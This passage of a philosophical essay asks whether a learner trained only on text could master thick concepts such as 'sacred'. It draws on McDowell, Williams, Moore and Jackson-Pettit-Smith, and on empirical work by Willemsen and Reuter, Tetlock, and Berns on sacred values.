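McDowell drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule, a connection that Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations* examines in detail. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to add 2, does so correctly up to 1,000, and then writes 1,004 and 1,008. The pupil thinks he is going on in the same way, and his earlier answers fit his rule as well as ours. People agree about what counts as going on in the same way because they share certain reactions and interests. An outsider who has seen twenty sacred things, but doesn't share or understand the insiders' interests, is in the pupil's position. She can't tell which of the many similarities between them matter.

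Even if the outsider would fail to master "sacred", the description and the evaluation could still be separate parts of the concept. The Stanford entry describes a proposal by Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, who analyse "distributively just" as meaning that a distribution is good because of certain properties that make any distribution good, without specifying which ones. By analogy, "sacred" might mean that something deserves reverence because of certain connections with a community's gods or founders. An outsider could understand this definition without knowing which connections count. For example, a saint's finger bone might be sacred but not his bills, though both are connected with him. She would need to know what insiders value before she could apply the concept.

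McDowell, Elstein and Hurka agree that the learner has to find out what insiders care about. This point therefore matters more for text-only learning than the dispute between McDowell and his critics about the structure of thick concepts.

### Following a practice without sharing it

Bernard Williams accepted that an observer has to grasp the evaluative point of a thick concept, but he denied that the observer has to share it. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he described a sympathetic observer, such as an anthropologist, who imagines holding a community's values. The observer can report how people use a concept, anticipate their next use of it and even join their discussions. But the concept may never become his own. Williams gave concepts from religion and witchcraft as examples.

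Williams compared this to slang that only the members of a school may use. If pupils call one of the buildings "Weeds", a visitor can't properly say that Robertson is at Weeds. He can say that Smith said so, and that what Smith said is true. English offers a similar way of talking about the sacred without endorsing it. An anthropologist who would never say "That spring is sacred" can say "That spring is sacred to the villagers." ("Cruel" doesn't work like this, since a joke that is cruel to the villagers is one that hurts them.)

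The philosopher A. W. Moore later distinguished two ways of grasping a thick concept. Someone with a disengaged grasp can recognise when the concept applies and understand other people who use it. Someone with an engaged grasp is also prepared to use the concept herself, in how she thinks and lives, which roughly requires sharing the beliefs and values that give it a point. For example, a man who isn't Jewish may know as well as his observant Jewish colleague which kinds of work the Sabbath forbids, and he may avoid telephoning her on a Saturday. But she arranges her week around the Sabbath, and he doesn't think it places any obligation on him.

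Moore's distinction also helps with one of Williams's stranger claims, that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge. Williams imagined a "hypertraditional" society whose members use only thick concepts and never ask whether their way of life is right. A woman there knows that a certain grove is sacred. Williams thought that if she reflected on her people's outlook and rejected it, she could lose the concept and, with it, her knowledge about the grove. The Stanford entry objects that she might keep the concept and merely stop using it. In Moore's terms, she has lost her engaged grasp of the concept but kept a disengaged one. She could still tell a visitor which trees not to cut, probably without error.

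Disengaged grasp covers association and application, but engaged grasp is not quite the same as appreciation. The woman who has left her tradition may still appreciate why the grove mattered, and a neighbour who observes every prohibition may do so only from habit.

The sympathetic observer can also compare the villagers' spring with something he himself cares about, such as his mother's grave. A learner that valued nothing would have to rely entirely on what people had written.

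### Whether there is a pattern to learn

McDowell's argument is often taken to support the stronger claim that thick terms are shapeless, meaning that the things a thick term applies to have nothing in common that anyone could pick out without using evaluative ideas. The Stanford entry notes how hard it is to say what the many ways of being cruel share without relying on an understanding of cruelty. The task looks at least as hard for "sacred", which people have applied to rivers, books, days of the week, cows and promises to the dead. If the term is shapeless, the similarities that let people apply it to new cases must themselves be evaluative.

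Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that learners must be picking up some pattern, because children hear moral words applied to a limited number of examples and then apply them to new ones, mostly as other people do. Suppose two villagers each judge whether six unfamiliar objects are sacred. If their earlier examples gave them no guidance and they tossed coins, they would agree about all six only once in 64 attempts on average. If they regularly agree, something they learned from the earlier examples must be guiding them both.

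A defender of shapelessness can answer that insiders are guided by an evaluative similarity, which is that certain things deserve reverence. But people have no sense organ for detecting this. Two objects can't differ in whether they deserve reverence unless they also differ in some other way, such as their material, their history or what somebody once did with them. Anyone who detects what deserves reverence must be responding to these other features, so there must be some pattern among them.

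This reply seems right as far as it goes, but perhaps no one can state the pattern. People can recognise a friend's face, for example, without being able to describe it well enough for a stranger to find him in a crowd. The pattern also doesn't have to be part of the word's meaning. People talked about water for thousands of years before chemists discovered that it was H₂O.

The villagers' sacred objects may also form a pattern only from the insiders' point of view. To a creature with no interest in ancestors, gods or the dead, they could look like a random collection, even if a long enough formula picked out every one of them. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would then be right that there is something to learn, and McDowell would be right that people learn it through what they care about.

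The argument from finite learning is encouraging for text-only learners because it implies that a limited number of examples can be enough, but it doesn't show that written examples are enough. A child in the village learns from seeing the spring, hearing her father's voice change and getting a slap for throwing stones into the water.

### Cancelling the evaluation

If the evaluation in a thick term is separable from the description, a speaker might be able to use the term and take the evaluation back. People can easily take back things they only hint at. If someone invites you to a party and you say "I have to work", you suggest that you aren't coming, but you can add that you'll come anyway. It is much odder to say that taking the last piece of cake is selfish and then add that you don't mean it's bad in any way.

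In 2020, Willemsen and Reuter, in *Separability and the Effect of Valence. An Empirical Study of Thick Concepts*, reported what they describe as the first experiment on whether ordinary speakers can separate the two. The answer depended on valence. Speakers could not cancel the evaluation in negative thick terms, but they could cancel it in positive ones. After three follow-up studies, Willemsen and Reuter concluded that the best explanation is a difference in the social norms for praising and condemning people. (Baumgartner gave a similar explanation for the patterns he found in sentences about people and animals.)

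If "sacred" behaves like the positive terms, an unbeliever can use it without committing herself to anything. This sounds plausible, since a guide could say "This is a sacred spring, though I don't mean there's anything good about it", and her listeners would probably take her to mean that it is sacred to somebody. But "They desecrated the spring, though I don't mean they did anything bad" sounds much closer to a contradiction.

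But the experiment can't settle the dispute about outsiders. If social norms explain the results, they are direct evidence of what speakers expect of one another but only indirect evidence of how concepts are structured. The Stanford entry adds that speakers can also drop an evaluation, even a negative one, less directly. For example, someone can complain that this year's carnival wasn't lewd and hope that next year's will be. More importantly, a cancellation test measures what speakers can do with a concept they already have. A woman who can call a spring sacred without revering it may have learned the word as a child, when she did revere it.

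People who reject a thick term's values often avoid the term, even in questions and denials. Those who object to the idea of chastity don't want to say either that Isolde is chaste or that she isn't, since both remarks seem to accept the standard. Similarly, an atheist may refuse to say whether a cartoon is blasphemous. A text-only learner could pick up this reluctance, because writers often explain why they won't use a word.

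### Taboo trade-offs

People who hold something sacred also refuse to put a price on it. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that nobody may compare it with ordinary goods or exchange it for them. The term is broader than the everyday word "sacred" because the value doesn't have to be religious. For some people, racial equality or individual freedom is a sacred value.

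A taboo trade-off exchanges a sacred value for an ordinary one, such as a vote for money. A routine trade-off exchanges ordinary goods, and a tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another, such as one child's life against another's. Fiske and Tetlock point out in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people who have to estimate what their children are worth in money find the question offensive as well as confusing.

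In their first experiment, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups and identified 90 of them as clear libertarians, conservatives, liberals or socialists. The students judged five routine transactions, such as buying food, and nine that the researchers expected to be taboo, such as buying votes, body organs or a substitute to serve one's prison sentence. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo transactions and 2.68 for the routine ones. But the taboo transactions hardly bothered the libertarians, and the socialists objected more than anyone else to the routine ones. To predict these reactions, a learner would have to know who was judging as well as what the transaction was.

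Drawing on the anthropologist Alan Fiske, Tetlock and colleagues propose that people object when someone applies market pricing to a relationship that their community runs on other principles, such as sharing within a family, obedience to legitimate authority or equal votes for all. This is the sort of pattern that Jackson, Pettit and Smith say must exist, and an outsider can state it without endorsing anyone's values. But to use it, she has to know which principle the community thinks should govern each relationship.

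The second experiment showed that merely thinking about a taboo trade-off can be an offence. The researchers gave 228 people a story about Robert, a hospital director. In the taboo version, he could save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant, or spend the $1,000,000 on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had one liver and had to choose which of two dying boys would receive it. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, while others read that he found it hard and thought about it for a long time. The table gives each group's average outrage on the same scale.

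| Robert's choice | Quick and easy | Long and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: saved Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Taboo: kept the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Tragic: saved Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Tragic: saved the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Readers thought worse of Robert for hesitating between a child and money, even if he saved the child, but better of him for hesitating between two children. Tetlock and colleagues' explanation is that, for sacred values, "to compare is to destroy." A simpler explanation is that hesitation reveals character, since a man who struggles to choose between a boy and new equipment probably doesn't value the boy enough. The rule is subtle under either explanation, but the experiment presented everything in writing, so the task itself doesn't put a text-only learner at a disadvantage.

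People don't always apply the rule strictly. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that they often accept a violation of a sacred value if someone redescribes it as a routine or tragic trade-off. For example, Robert might say that the new equipment would save other children's lives. A learner that had memorised "never trade a life for money" would miss how readily people accept the trade after hearing this.

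### Sacred values in the brain

Tetlock's participants only said what they thought of other people's trades. In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) offered people real money to disavow, in writing, statements of their own values.

Forty-three adults took part, 32 of them in a brain scanner. They first read 124 statements one at a time without making any decision. The statements formed 62 opposing pairs, some trivial ("You are a Pepsi drinker") and some serious ("You are willing to kill an innocent human being"). The participants then chose the statement in each pair that was true of them, and said whether they would hypothetically take money to give it up.

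The participants learned about an auction only after the scan. For each answer, they could name a price between $1 and $100 or refuse to sell. They then rolled dice to produce an amount up to $100, and an answer sold if that amount was higher than its price. Finally, everyone signed a document listing their values, with each answer they had sold replaced by the opposite statement. Berns and colleagues counted an answer as sacred if the person refused to sell it.

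Participants put an average of 58.6% of their answers up for sale, though the share ranged from 8.1% to 100% between individuals. In a survey 6 to 14 months later, they gave the same answer for 96.4% of the sacred items. They gave right and wrong as their reason for 73.2% of their sacred choices, compared with 27.8% of the choices they had been willing to sell.

The brain scans came from the opening phase, before anyone had mentioned money. Statements about values that people later refused to sell produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction, which other studies have linked to judgments of right and wrong, and in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which they have linked to retrieving rules. Statements about values that people later offered for sale produced more activity in parts of the parietal cortex linked to weighing costs and benefits. Sacred values did not produce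 the most activity in regions that track reward, which they should have done if they were simply things people want extremely badly. Berns and colleagues conclude that people retrieve sacred values as rules and don't calculate their worth.

The difference in the prefrontal region remained when the team excluded statements about anything illegal, and when they accounted for a word like "God" having more associations than "Pepsi". But the same region is active in many language tasks, so its activity is only suggestive evidence that someone is retrieving a rule.

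The measure of sacredness has two weaknesses. Signing a document that says you would kill someone doesn't commit you to doing it. Participants were also paid the average over all 62 items, so selling one more answer, even at the $100 limit, added only about $1.60. Berns and colleagues argue that a higher limit would have made little difference, because few people named prices near $100. Still, some participants may have kept an answer because changing it wasn't worth the trouble.

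A later study, *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, scanned supporters of an Al Qaeda associate as they rated their willingness to fight and die for various values. The ratings averaged 6.61 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for others, and participants rated sacred values faster. As in the auction study, sacred values produced less activity in parietal regions. But they also produced less activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, which largely overlaps with the region where Berns and colleagues found more. Deciding whether to die for something is a different task from reading a statement about it, which may explain the conflict. The review *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* also warns against generalising from samples chosen for their extreme views.

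If Berns and colleagues are right that people represent sacred values as rules, text-only learners have an advantage with these values that they lack with pain. Text can convey a rule such as "Never sell your vote" much more fully than it can convey a migraine, and a learner could retrieve the rule whenever somebody offered to buy a vote.

But a learner who knew a list of rules would still lack two things. The learner wouldn't know what to do with the copy of the relic, which no existing rule covers, and might know a rule without being bound by it. A participant who sold her answer about God presumably knew that many people would never do so. Those who refused also reacted to seeing their values contradicted. The right amygdala, a region involved in emotional arousal, was most active for statements that people had rejected and would not accept for money. Berns and colleagues take this as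 a sign of the outrage that Tetlock describes.

### What correct use would prove

If a text-only learner applied "sacred" to new cases as well as insiders do, including the copy of the relic, that would be impressive, but it would not refute McDowell. His argument concerns an outsider who doesn't understand what insiders value. The learner's texts would include sermons, prayers, complaints about desecration and arguments over what belongs in a museum, all written by people expressing their evaluations. The direction for sanctity that Yu and colleagues found inside language models also came from text of this kind. A learner trained on such text is more like Williams's sympathetic observer, at least in the evidence it has.

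To challenge McDowell, researchers would have to remove evaluations from what the learner reads. They could give it neutral descriptions of several thousand objects, mark the sacred ones with a meaningless word, and see whether it sorted new objects as insiders do. Neutral descriptions would be difficult to write because, even without "holy", words like "pilgrim" and "martyr" reveal what people revere, and so does the choice to mention that a woman died beside a spring.

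The results would also be hard to interpret. If the learner failed, it might just have been too weak to find the pattern. If it succeeded, that would count against McDowell only if it had found a neutral pattern, rather than working out from the labels what the villagers cared about. Researchers would need to examine the learner's internal workings to tell which it had done.

If a learner used the concept correctly after training on ordinary text, that would support Williams, since it would show that a learner can follow a practice from what insiders and others have written about it. The learner would have most of what Moore calls a disengaged grasp. Whether it could also get an engaged grasp from text depends more on the learner than on the text. A man who reads scripture by himself and starts keeping the Sabbath because of it has acquired a commitment by reading. He could do so because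 he already had a life to rearrange, including Saturdays he might have spent on something else. Berns's auction would be a poor test of whether a language model had done the same, because unless the model wanted the money, it would give up nothing by refusing every offer.
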